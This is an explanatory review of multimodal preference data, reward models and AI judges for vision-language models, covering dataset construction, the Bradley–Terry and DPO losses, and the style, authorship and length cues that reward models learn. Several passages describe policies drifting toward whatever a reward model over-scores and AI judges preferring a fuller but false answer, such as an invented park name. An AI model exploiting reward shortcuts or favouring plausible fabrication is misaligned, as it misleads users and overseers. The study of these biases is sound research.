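# Dataset bias in multimodal preference data and its effects on reward models and vision-language models

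## How preference pairs are used to train vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Its developers first train it on images with accompanying text, then on questions paired with good answers. Often they add a last stage in which it learns from preferences, which are judgements that one answer is better than another. Each preference pair used in this stage consists of an image, a question and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Ideally the two answers differ only in quality, but the chosen answers in a dataset may also be longer, come mostly from one model, or share a style. Such differences are called dataset bias, and a model trained on the pairs can learn them too.

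The method comes from text-only language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) applied it to images with a model called LLaVA-RLHF. Crowdworkers compared two answers at a time. According to *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), they were instructed to prefer the answer that best fitted the image and had the fewest hallucinations, which are statements about the image that it does not support.

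Hallucination was the natural target for preference training. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) reported that human checkers found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of answers from GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model. The researchers blamed the earlier training stage, which gives a model good answers to imitate but no feedback on what separates a good answer from a bad one.

### From a photograph to a labelled pair

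A user might give a vision-language model a photograph of a street with a clock on one of the buildings and ask, "What time does the clock show?" The model picks each word partly at random, so two runs can give different answers. The first might be "The clock shows about 11:20" and the second "The clock shows four o'clock, and the street is busy with people on their way home."

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) generates both answers in a pair with the same model and settings, changing only the random seed, so that the answers share a style and differ mainly in content. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) instead collects answers to each question from at least four models, drawn at random from a pool of twelve. The answers are more varied as a result, but a good answer can also differ from a bad one in more ways.

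Next, a person or an automated labeller decides which answer is better. For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) employed more than 50 annotators for two months, and questions that called for long answers took over eight minutes each on average. For *WildVision*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected votes from the public through a website where visitors upload an image, chat with two anonymous models and pick the better reply.

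A vision-language model can label preference pairs more cheaply than human annotators when prompted to choose the better of two answers or to score them. Li and colleagues had GPT-4V rate each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. They labelled the answer with the higher average score as chosen and discarded ties. They reported a cost of $0.004 per sample, against $0.50 for the human labels of LLaVA-RLHF. On 200 comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, exactly as often as the humans agreed with one another. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues simplify the judging task by splitting each answer into single claims and turning each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" They prefer the answer with fewer claims that the judge rejects.

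When the correct answer to a problem is known, solutions can be labelled as chosen or rejected without a judge. In *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) sample several worked solutions to a problem and mark those that reach the known answer as chosen and the others as rejected.

All these labels rank answers that models had already written. Other datasets construct one side of the pair, a distinction that *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* describes as ranking versus construction. For *RLHF-V*, annotators corrected the wrong parts of a model's answer, then used the corrected text as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) instead used an existing good answer as the chosen one and had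 GPT-4V insert plausible errors to make the rejected one, a method they named POVID. For questions without a known answer, Wang and colleagues cut a model's answer in half and have the model finish it again without the image. They use this new ending as the second half of the rejected answer because they expect it to contain more hallucinations.

In the clock example the labeller reads the dial, chooses "11:20" and rejects "four o'clock". The pair is ready for training.

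### Training the reward model

A multimodal reward model learns from many preference pairs to score an answer, given the image and the question. It is usually built from an existing vision-language model. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with a small "score head" that outputs one number. It then trains the language part and the score head but freezes the image encoder. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also freezes the image encoder. Preference training in these models therefore changes how the language part uses the image, but not the features the encoder extracts.

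The standard training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the image and question together, $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected answer, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the model's probability that the labeller prefers $y_c$. The logarithm is natural. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average $L$ over the dataset.

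Suppose the reward model initially gives both clock answers a score of 1. The gap is 0, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$, the same as for a coin toss. After some training, "11:20" scores 3 and "four o'clock" still scores 1. The gap is then 2, $\sigma(2) \approx 0.881$, and the loss falls to about 0.127. If "four o'clock" scored 2 points higher instead, the loss would be about 2.127. The gradient that widens the gap has magnitude $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, which falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to about 0.12 at a gap of 2, so most of the learning comes from pairs that the model cannot yet tell apart.

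The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a score means little except in comparison with scores for other answers to the same question. The formula also doesn't include the reason the chosen answer is better. If the chosen answers in a dataset happen to be shorter, a model can lower its loss by scoring short answers higher, without reading the clock.

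### Numbers, written verdicts, or both

These reward models output only a score, with no explanation. They are fast, which matters when training requires millions of scores.

A second kind of reward model receives both answers, often writes a critique of each, and then writes a verdict such as "1" or "2". In the simplest version, the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct verdict. A newer version uses reinforcement learning, where the model gets one point when its verdict matches the label and another when its output has the required format. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent shift in the field from models that output numbers to models that write text. The labels still come from preference pairs, so changing the format does not by itself remove a bias in the data.

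Some reward models produce both a critique and a score. The one in *MM-RLHF* writes a critique first, and a score head then rates the answer using that critique. The annotators' notes were accurate but too brief to help much as training text, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o expand them, with instructions not to add new claims. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained one model with the Bradley–Terry loss and another that writes a critique and gives a score.

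Neither reward model format is more accurate on every task. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained the main types on the same set of about 200,000 preference pairs and tested how often each picked the better answer. A model that reasons in writing scored 99.6% on safety questions and 79.6% on coding questions, while one that outputs only a number scored 42.9% and 49.3%. The number-only model did better on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of general, hallucination and reasoning questions about images, scoring 75.6% against 71.4%. The researchers suspected that it did worse on safety and coding because it lacked training examples of them, not because it was less capable. They built their own reward model on the number-only design because it takes less compute to run.

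### What the score is for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which involves no further training. The vision-language model writes N answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. With the clock photograph and N = 2, the user gets "11:20". A larger N makes it more likely that the answers include a good one, but also that they include one the reward model scores too highly.

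Reinforcement learning builds the preference into the model itself. The vision-language model in training, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Left unchecked, this would drive the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including odd answers unlike anything in the preference data. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The policy maximises expected reward minus beta times KL divergence:

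$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from that model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over answers sampled from the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that is 20 times more probable under the policy than under the starting model has a penalty of $0.1 \times \log 20 \approx 0.3$ points of reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model but limits how far training can raise the reward.

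Most of this training uses one of two algorithms, which differ in how they measure whether a score is good for a given question. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the reward. It makes answers that score above the prediction more probable, and clips each update so that no single step moves the policy far. Zang and colleagues used PPO to train a chat model from their reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. If eight answers about the clock average 1.5 and "11:20" scores 3, that answer becomes more probable. The experiments in *BaseReward* used GRPO with groups of eight.

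The score can also produce new preference pairs. One samples several answers, takes a high-scoring one as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected, and trains the policy on the result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model during training. DPO rests on a piece of algebra. For the policy that best satisfies the KL-penalised objective, the reward must equal $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the question. Put this into the Bradley–Terry loss and the extra term cancels, because both answers belong to the same question:

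$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

DPO replaces the reward model's score with the policy's own probabilities. Many developers skip the reward model and run DPO directly on a public dataset, as Li and colleagues did with VLFeedback. In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang and colleagues used their reward model to build the pairs, then trained with a mixture of DPO and two other losses. Wang, Chen and colleagues had devised that mixture after finding that DPO alone produced repetitive answers and poor reasoning on large datasets.

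A model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, since the log-ratio in the DPO formula is a score for an answer. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues averaged this score over the words of each answer, to stop it favouring short ones, and used it to choose the best of 32 answers. The share of image descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 10.5% to 6.8%.

### The main public datasets

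| Dataset | Year | Size | Who wrote the answers | Who or what labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 2023 | about 1,400 pairs | Muffin, an open model; people wrote the corrections | People, by correcting errors |
| VLFeedback | 2023, expanded 2024 | 82,400 questions, 399,400 pairs | 12 models, including GPT-4V | GPT-4V |
| POVID | 2024 | about 17,000 pairs | Chosen: existing LLaVA training data; rejected: the same text with errors from GPT-4V | Nobody; the construction fixes the label |
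| RLAIF-V | 2024 | 83,132 pairs | One model per pair (LLaVA 1.5 or OmniLMM) | LLaVA-NeXT 34B or OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim |
| WildVision-Battle | 2024 | 8,076 votes | More than 20 models | Visitors to a public website |
| MMPR | 2024 | about 3 million pairs | InternVL2 models | A match with the known answer, or the construction |
| MM-RLHF | 2025 | 30,000 questions, over 120,000 pairs | Qwen2-VL-72B, LLaVA-OV-72B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet; LLaVA-Video-72B for video | More than 50 paid annotators |

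The dataset sizes are counts of different things. Of the 8,076 WildVision votes, 979 were ties and 1,326 called both answers bad, which leaves 5,771 with a winner. The RLAIF-V total is the count that Wang and colleagues give for the released data in *Skywork-VL Reward*. The published version of RLHF-V also draws on more models than the original paper suggests. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that Muffin generated only 38.7% of its answers and four other models generated the rest. In MM-RLHF, annotators also supplied a correct answer when all the answers were equally poor, and deliberately added errors to one when all were equally good.

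Developers pool these collections. For example, RLAIF-V is part of the training data for *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, *Skywork-VL Reward* and *Omni-Reward*, so a quirk in one dataset can turn up in several reward models.

### Where learned rewards are still in use

As of 2026, a learned reward is no longer the obvious choice for every task. If a question has a known answer, a short program can score the policy's output 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This rule does not give extra credit for long or confident prose.

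A rule-based reward covers only some of the questions people ask. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared it with a learned reward by training a 3-billion-parameter model with each. The rule raised the model's accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, from 61.8% to 63.1%, but lowered its win rate on everyday questions from WildVision from 48.4% to 46.4%. The learned reward lowered MathVista accuracy to 60.9% and raised the WildVision win rate to 54.0%. A hybrid, which gives full marks for a match and otherwise uses the learned score, reached 64.3% on MathVista and 54.0% on WildVision.

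This is one small open model, and most of the published evidence on multimodal rewards comes from open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. Still, the division makes sense. Rules score answers to mathematics and other checkable questions, while learned rewards remain mainly for open-ended tasks, such as describing a scene or discussing a photograph, where no program can check whether an answer is good. Wang, Huo and colleagues still describe training against a learned reward as a common way to align vision-language models in 2026, and note that developers now also use reward models to re-rank finished answers.

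## How the construction of preference pairs creates misleading cues

A reward model can learn anything that separates chosen answers from rejected ones, and correctness is only part of that. In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues split the difference between the two answers into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour people prefer, such as describing the image truthfully. $Y_s$ is a shallow bias, a feature that correlates with the label in this dataset but did not affect anyone's judgement, such as a phrase often used by whoever wrote the chosen answers. $Y_n$ is random variation in wording, such as two ways of stating the same time. Ideally the reward model would learn only $Y_p$. The size and form of $Y_s$ depend on how the developers made the pairs.

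| How developers make the pairs | Example | What else separates chosen from rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rank answers from a fixed set of models | MM-RLHF | The style of the stronger models |
| Set a reference answer against one model's outputs | Parts of the IXC-2.5-Reward data | Who wrote the answer |
| Add errors to a correct answer | POVID | Traces of the edit, such as irrelevant additions |
| Correct a flawed answer by hand | RLHF-V | Length, and human wording in the corrected segments |
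| Check only the final answer | MMPR | Format and length; flawed reasoning can count as good |

### Ranking answers from a fixed set of models

In MM-RLHF, the answers about images come from the same four models, and annotators rank these answers. Stronger models win more often, and each model has its own style, such as a typical opening or frequent bullet points, so style can signal which answer wins. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) diagnose the faults of existing preference datasets in *DT2IT-MRM* and call this one textual style bias. A reward model trained on such rankings may judge an answer by its style instead of its content.

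If GPT-4o beats LLaVA-OV in 70% of their pairs, a reward model that could only tell the two styles apart would get 70% of those pairs right without using the images. This style cue is useful within the dataset, but not when the reward model scores several answers from a single policy, as in best-of-N or reinforcement learning. All the answers then come from the same model, and the reward model gives higher scores to those that happen to resemble GPT-4o's.

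Annotators add another cue when they break ties, because the answers they write are always chosen and the ones they deliberately damage are always rejected. VLFeedback uses responses from twelve models, which spreads the cue across more styles, but responses from a strong model such as GPT-4V can still be chosen disproportionately often.

*DT2IT-MRM* reports a result that fits this diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF. It scored 94.7% on a benchmark of 170 pairs sampled from MM-RLHF and 51.2% on VL-RewardBench, where guessing would give about 50%. A style cue would produce this gap, but so would differences in the questions or in what the annotators valued, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. The same model scored 75.7% on another outside benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, so much of what it learned carried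 over.

### Setting a reference answer against one model's outputs

For part of their training data, Zang and colleagues took questions with reference answers and used the reference as the chosen answer. Their own model, IXC-2.5, generated several other answers to each question, and GPT-4o picked out ones that were worse than the reference to use as rejected answers. Every chosen answer in these pairs therefore comes from an existing dataset and every rejected one from IXC-2.5.

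Which model wrote a response predicts the label every time here, so it is a stronger cue than in MM-RLHF, where a weaker model sometimes wins. The check by GPT-4o makes the labels more reliable but doesn't weaken the cue, because pairs in which IXC-2.5 did better are never added with their labels swapped. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues find the problem in the general questions and in those about text-rich images such as charts and diagrams. For mathematics, Zang and colleagues used a program to compare generated solutions with the known answer, so both responses in a pair can come from the same model.

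Zang and colleagues also removed pairs whose chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one, so that the reward model would not equate length with quality. But the filter keeps pairs whose chosen answer is much shorter, and these could teach the model to prefer short answers.

### Adding errors to correct answers

POVID seems to avoid the authorship problem, because the rejected answer is a light edit of the chosen one. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4V to rewrite the chosen answer so that it kept the main meaning but was wrong about the image. For captions, they suggested adding objects that often appear in such scenes, changing the number of things or the relations between them, or altering attributes such as colour.

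One of their published examples describes two men in a small boat with a television on board. The altered caption gives the men fishing poles, has the standing man sit down, and has both men watch the television. The edit mostly adds details, so the caption grows from 89 words to 107. Another example asks whether a person is standing next to water. The correct answer mentions a lake at sunset. The altered answer puts the man on an ice field and adds a few buildings in the distance, which are irrelevant to the question.

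Such additions can reveal which answer is labeled as worse. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on POVID and found that the models had learned to associate descriptions irrelevant to the question with bad answers. To test this, they slightly edited both answers in a pair. The reward model then stopped giving the correct answer the higher score, as did a text-only reward model trained on the same pairs without the images.

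The clock photograph from the previous section shows how an edit of this kind could work. The rejected answer there was "The clock shows four o'clock, and the street is busy with people on their way home." Now move the remark about the street to the correct answer:

- "The clock shows about 11:20, and the street is busy with people on their way home."
- "The clock shows four o'clock."

The time on the dial has not changed, so the first answer is still correct. A reward model that had learned to penalise irrelevant description would give that answer a lower score, and could prefer the one with the wrong time.

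The edited pair in *The Devil Is in the Details* is a single example, so it can't establish a failure rate. The text-only reward model provides broader evidence. It picked the chosen answer in 99.5% of held-out POVID pairs from the text alone, compared with 100.0% for the model that also received the images.

Zhou and colleagues also produced rejected answers during training by adding noise to the image and recording the model's most likely next word at each point in the correct answer. Because each word is predicted from the preceding correct text rather than the preceding rejected words, the rejected answer may be incoherent, which could itself be a cue.

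POVID was still useful despite these problems. When Zhou and colleagues used DPO to train the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the GPT-4V edits, the share of its captions that mentioned an object missing from the image fell from 66.8% to 39.6%. Training on VLFeedback instead reduced the share only to 56.3%. A dataset with an obvious cue can still improve a policy, particularly when the cue (here, unneeded extra description) often accompanies the fault that developers want to remove.

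### Correcting errors by hand

In RLHF-V, people edit in the opposite direction, from a flawed answer to a correct one. The corrected answers average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments each. Objects account for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3% and numbers for 16.5%. The rest of each answer is unchanged. Yu and colleagues argued that the pairs therefore exclude both shallow bias and random variation in wording, leaving only the preferred behaviour.

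Later measurements don't support such a strong claim. Li and colleagues used a larger release of RLHF-V, with 5,665 questions instead of the original release's 1,400 or so. The chosen answer was longer in 67.8% of pairs. Their text-only reward model picked the chosen answer 85.5% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the model with images.

One likely reason is that the authorship cue has moved from the whole answer into the corrected segments, where a person wrote one version and a model wrote the other. Some of the accuracy may also come from general knowledge. A model trained on a lot of text about kitchens can often pick correctly between "a toaster on the counter" and "a toaster on the chair" without checking the photograph, because the first is more likely.

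### Checking only the final answer

Most of MMPR consists of worked solutions that Wang and colleagues sorted by whether the final answer matched the known one, so a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning is still labeled "chosen". Suppose a model reasons correctly on 60% of multiple-choice questions and guesses among four options on the rest. It will get 60% + 10% = 70% right, and one in seven of its "chosen" solutions will be a lucky guess.

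An example from Wang and colleagues shows how loose the reasoning can be. The question is why a person might own a teddy bear with a ribbon, coloured pencils and a patterned blanket. One option is that the person is a child who likes to play and draw, which the chosen solution rules out because it does not account for the blanket. The solution then selects the option that the bear was a gift and the owner is a fan of art, which does not mention the blanket either. That option matches the answer key, so training on this pair encourages a reward model to score the argument highly.

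Solutions without a clear final answer also go into the rejected group. A reward model can identify these by checking for a final answer line, without following the mathematics. The longest rejected solution has 4,097 tokens (word pieces), about twice as many as the longest chosen one. This is just above 4,096, a common output limit, which suggests that some rejected solutions were cut off when they reached the limit.

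Another 750,000 or so pairs in MMPR have no known correct answer. In these pairs, the rejected response is the one the model finished without seeing the image. Responses finished this way tend to be shorter, so the reward model can tell the two apart by length, which is simpler than looking for hallucinations.

### The length cue reverses between datasets

Li and colleagues found that the chosen answer is the longer one in 31.5% of pairs in POVID, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 67.8% in RLHF-V. Pooling these datasets therefore gives a reward model conflicting evidence about whether to favor longer answers, unless it can also distinguish which dataset a pair came from.

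The direction of the length gap can change within one dataset. In MMPR, chosen solutions to questions with a known answer average 300.0 tokens, and rejected ones average 350.5. For questions without a known answer, chosen responses average 211.4 tokens and rejected ones 171.2. Both gaps result from how the rejected responses were made, since failed solutions tend to run long and endings written without the image tend to be short.

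Length is the easiest cue to count, but it doesn't fully explain the accuracy of text-only reward models. Always picking the shorter answer gets at most 68.5% of POVID right, even ignoring ties, while the text-only reward model gets 99.5%. Li and colleagues also removed pairs from each test set until the chosen answer was longer exactly as often as the rejected one. The text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly, so they must have been using other features of the text. Length and these other features are text-only shortcuts if they predict the label in one dataset but fail on other data. A later section covers the transfer tests that show this.

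### Random noise and systematic bias

Labels can also be wrong at random, as when a tired annotator clicks on the wrong answer. This is less harmful than a systematic bias, for a reason that follows from the Bradley–Terry loss. If careful labellers would prefer answer A with probability $p$, and a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, the observed probability is

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

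With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this gives 0.82. The score gap that minimises the loss shrinks from $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ to $\log(0.82/0.18) \approx 1.5$, but answer A still scores higher, as it does whenever fewer than half the labels are flipped. Random errors make the preference look weaker and slow learning, but more data helps average them out.

If the longer answer is chosen in a share $q$ of pairs, a model that sees only which answer is longer minimises its loss by scoring the longer answer $\log(q/(1-q))$ higher than the shorter one. This gap is about +0.74 for RLHF-V and, ignoring ties, about −0.78 for POVID. A larger sample of the same data would make these estimates more precise but would not bring them closer to zero. A real reward model also sees the content, and it would have little use for length if it could always check the answer against the image, so the cue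 matters most on pairs where it can't easily do that.

Some errors that look random follow a pattern. Wang and colleagues left VQAv2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs, out of their final-answer check because its known answers are single words or short phrases. A program that looks for a match would reject a correct full sentence or a synonym, and together these errors would train the reward model to penalize full sentences. An AI judge that cannot answer the question itself can also produce errors with a pattern, as the next section explains.

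This distinction helps interpret another experiment from *DT2IT-MRM*. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on 470,000 of their own pairs and another on those pairs plus a similar number of uncleaned pairs from five public datasets, including POVID, VLFeedback and MM-RLHF. Combined accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 79.4% to 75.5% with the public data, which the researchers took as a sign of considerable noise in it. Yet accuracy on the benchmark sampled from MM-RLHF rose from 84.7% to 92.9%. Random noise alone would not raise any score, so part of the change must come from something specific to MM-RLHF, whether a misleading cue or training on similar questions.

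### Uniform preference strength

The label in a preference pair records which answer won, but not by how much. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues point out that most pairs in the IXC-2.5-Reward data and MMPR have a clear winner and few are close. They warn that a reward model trained on such data needs a great deal of it and tends to overfit.

Pairs with a clear winner also make misleading cues more useful. A good answer and a plainly bad one usually differ in many ways, and a model can lower its loss by learning any of these differences. Once it has learned one, training does little to teach it another, because the gradient shrinks as the score gap grows. A reward model that separates the pairs by authorship can therefore reach a low loss before it has learned much about the images. Closely matched pairs have fewer easy cues, but people disagree about them more often, so their labels are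 noisier.

MM-RLHF does contain close pairs, because Zhang and colleagues used every pair of answers with different ranks. Four ranked answers give up to six pairs, from first against fourth down to third against fourth. To keep the close ones from counting as much as the clear ones in DPO, they adjusted $\beta$ for each pair:

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between the scores their reward model gives the two answers, $\beta_0$ is the starting value of 0.1, $w$ limits the increase and $k$ sets how quickly it grows with the gap. A pair with no gap keeps $\beta_0$, and a pair with a very large gap gets almost $(1+w)\beta_0$. The method relies on the reward model to measure how strong a preference is. If that model has learned a style cue, a pair that differs strongly in style will get a large gap and therefore extra weight.

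### When a longer answer is better

Length and detail can be legitimate signs of a better answer. When a person asks for a description of a street, an answer that correctly covers the shops and traffic is better than one that mentions only the clock, but those details don't help someone who asks only for the time. The reversal of the length cue therefore doesn't prove bias by itself, since a good caption may need more words than a good solution to a geometry problem.

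A fairer test is whether people would still prefer the longer answer if both had the same author and every added statement were true and relevant. If they would, the added detail is part of the answer's quality; if not, length was a proxy for something else, such as which model wrote the answer. The length shares above cannot settle this because they reflect only word counts, not what the words contribute. To address the problem, the scoring instructions in *DT2IT-MRM* call for separate ratings of completeness and concision, with weights that depend on the question.

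Zang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tested their length filter by training their chat model against two versions of the reward model, one with the filter and one without. On WildVision, the chat model's answers averaged 361 tokens without the filter and 274 with it. The longer answers also scored higher on all four of the open-ended benchmarks they reported, for example 76.2 against 74.6 on WildVision. Zang and colleagues attributed the higher scores to AI judges that favour long answers even when the extra detail is unnecessary, and they kept the filter for the sake of users. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation, because the judges might have been rewarding useful detail.

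A second result suggests that the extra length was not needed. When the reward model picked the best of four answers from the filtered model, the WildVision score rose to 77.7, higher than the unfiltered model's, while the average length grew only from 274 to 283 tokens.

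## How AI judges put their own biases into the labels

Most large preference datasets rely on AI judges, mainly because they cost less than people. At the prices given earlier, labeling every question in VLFeedback would cost about $330 with GPT-4V and about $41,000 with human annotators. But if an AI judge favors something other than correctness, its labels will reflect that bias.

*DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang et al.) points out that VLFeedback, Skywork-VL Reward and the data for LLaVA-Critic, an open model trained to judge other models' answers, each used a proprietary model to compare candidate answers without a correct answer to check them against. This makes the judge's verdict unreliable when it can't answer the question itself.

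### When the judge cannot answer the question

A judge that can't read the dial in the clock photograph still has to choose between "11:20" and "four o'clock", so it has only the wording to go on. Suppose this happens on 30% of the pairs in a dataset, and the judge then always picks the more detailed answer, which is the better one 60% of the time. If the judge labels the other 70% of pairs correctly, 88% of all labels are right, but the other 12% all favour the more detailed answer, so the errors are a systematic bias rather than random noise.

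Recent models still have this problem. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges an image, a question and one answer to accept or reject, with no reference answer. The judges could answer 52.1% of a harder set of questions themselves on average, and rejected only 42.4% of the wrong answers. On an easier set, they could answer 93.2% and rejected 84% of the wrong answers.

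The two sets also differ in how their wrong answers were produced. Those in the harder set were real mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, while those in the easier set were mistakes it was asked to make. GPT-5.4 mini was also the weakest judge on the harder set, rejecting just 17.7% of its own errors. A model that misread a chart when answering will probably misread it again when judging.

### Judges that favour the fuller answer

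One example pairs a photograph of a park bench with a question about the park's name. One answer is that the name isn't visible. The other is a name, with the false claim that it is inscribed on the bench. Human annotators preferred the first answer, but the AI judge preferred the second. Yet when asked the question directly, the same model replied that the image doesn't show the name.

The example comes from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, in which Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on pairs with human preference labels. They call an answer more informative if it goes further beyond a minimal reply, by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. Their image reliance score measures how much the image helps a judge agree with the human labels:

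$$\text{IRS} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with image}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without image}}$$

On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o was 66.45% accurate with the image and 65.46% without it, a gain of 0.99 points. On VL-RewardBench, having the image raised its accuracy by 3.20 points. No judge gained more than about 4 points on either benchmark, and two open models did slightly worse on MLLM-as-a-Judge with the image.

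Informativeness bias compares accuracy on two groups of pairs, according to whether the better answer (the one humans preferred) says more or less than the other:

$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{better answer says more}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{better answer says less}}$$

A judge that is equally accurate on both groups has a bias of zero. These are the results for five of the judges on MLLM-as-a-Judge:

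| Judge | Accuracy when the better answer says more | Accuracy when it says less | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 points |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 points |

A sixth judge, LLaVA-1.6-34B, had a bias of 60.2 points.

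Overall accuracy hides the problem because the fuller answer is the worse one in only 32% of the pairs. A rule that always picked the fuller answer would be right about 68% of the time, more often than any of the eight judges. When Zou and colleagues resampled the benchmark so that pairs where the fuller answer is worse made up half of it, accuracy fell to around 55%. The table implies a similar figure for GPT-4o, whose accuracies on the two kinds of pair, 85.3% and 26.3%, average 55.8%.

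Fuller answers tend to be longer, so the judges might have preferred them for their length. To test this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordiness, without adding information, and kept the pairs whose lengths ended up within five words of each other. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7, so length explains only part of the bias. The test may overstate the bias that remains, because when the better answer is the shorter one, it gets padded, and a judge could reasonably mark it down for repeating itself.

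### How far these measurements can be trusted

GPT-4o was right on only 26.3% of the pairs in which the better answer says less. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so GPT-4o must have favored the fuller answer. These pairs may also be harder, because a short correct answer can be difficult to tell apart from a long one with a single false detail. That difficulty alone would produce a positive score, but it could only lower accuracy towards 50%.

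The method also treats the human labels as unbiased, and errors in them inflate the bias score. Suppose the fuller answer is truly better in 75% of pairs and annotators mislabel 10% of all pairs at random. Pairs labelled as favouring the less full answer then make up 30% of the data, and a quarter of them are mislabelled. A perfect judge would agree with the labels on 75% of those pairs and about 96% of the rest, for an apparent bias of 21 points. Zou and colleagues found many labelling errors and corrected them by hand before testing, which should shrink this effect but also makes the benchmark depend on their own judgement. Label noise on this scale could account for much of Phi-4-multimodal's bias score, but not for GPT-4o's.

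GPT-4o judged which answer was more informative from the text alone. People made the same choice 91% and 94% of the time on 100 pairs from each benchmark, so the measure is reasonable. Using it to test GPT-4o is somewhat circular, because the model's preferences might affect both the measure and the verdict, but Llama and LLaVA models show biases of similar size.

The image reliance score can mislead, because a small gain doesn't mean that a judge ignores the image. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) note that the visually correct answer in a curated pair is usually also the more fluent one, so a judge can reach the same accuracy by using the image or by reading the text alone. They took correct pieces of reasoning, changed one visual claim in each, and had judges score both versions. GPT-4o scored the correct version higher 65% of the time,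 averaged over four datasets. A judge that couldn't see the image should do so no more than 50% of the time.

Khanbayov and Kurban also examined a popular alternative test, which edits the image and checks whether the verdict changes. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision scored zero on this test, as a judge that couldn't see the image would, yet it had caught every planted error in the original images. It could have missed the edits. Zou and colleagues' data also suggest that the judges used the image to some extent, since removing it raised informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points.

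### Seeing the error and rewarding it anyway

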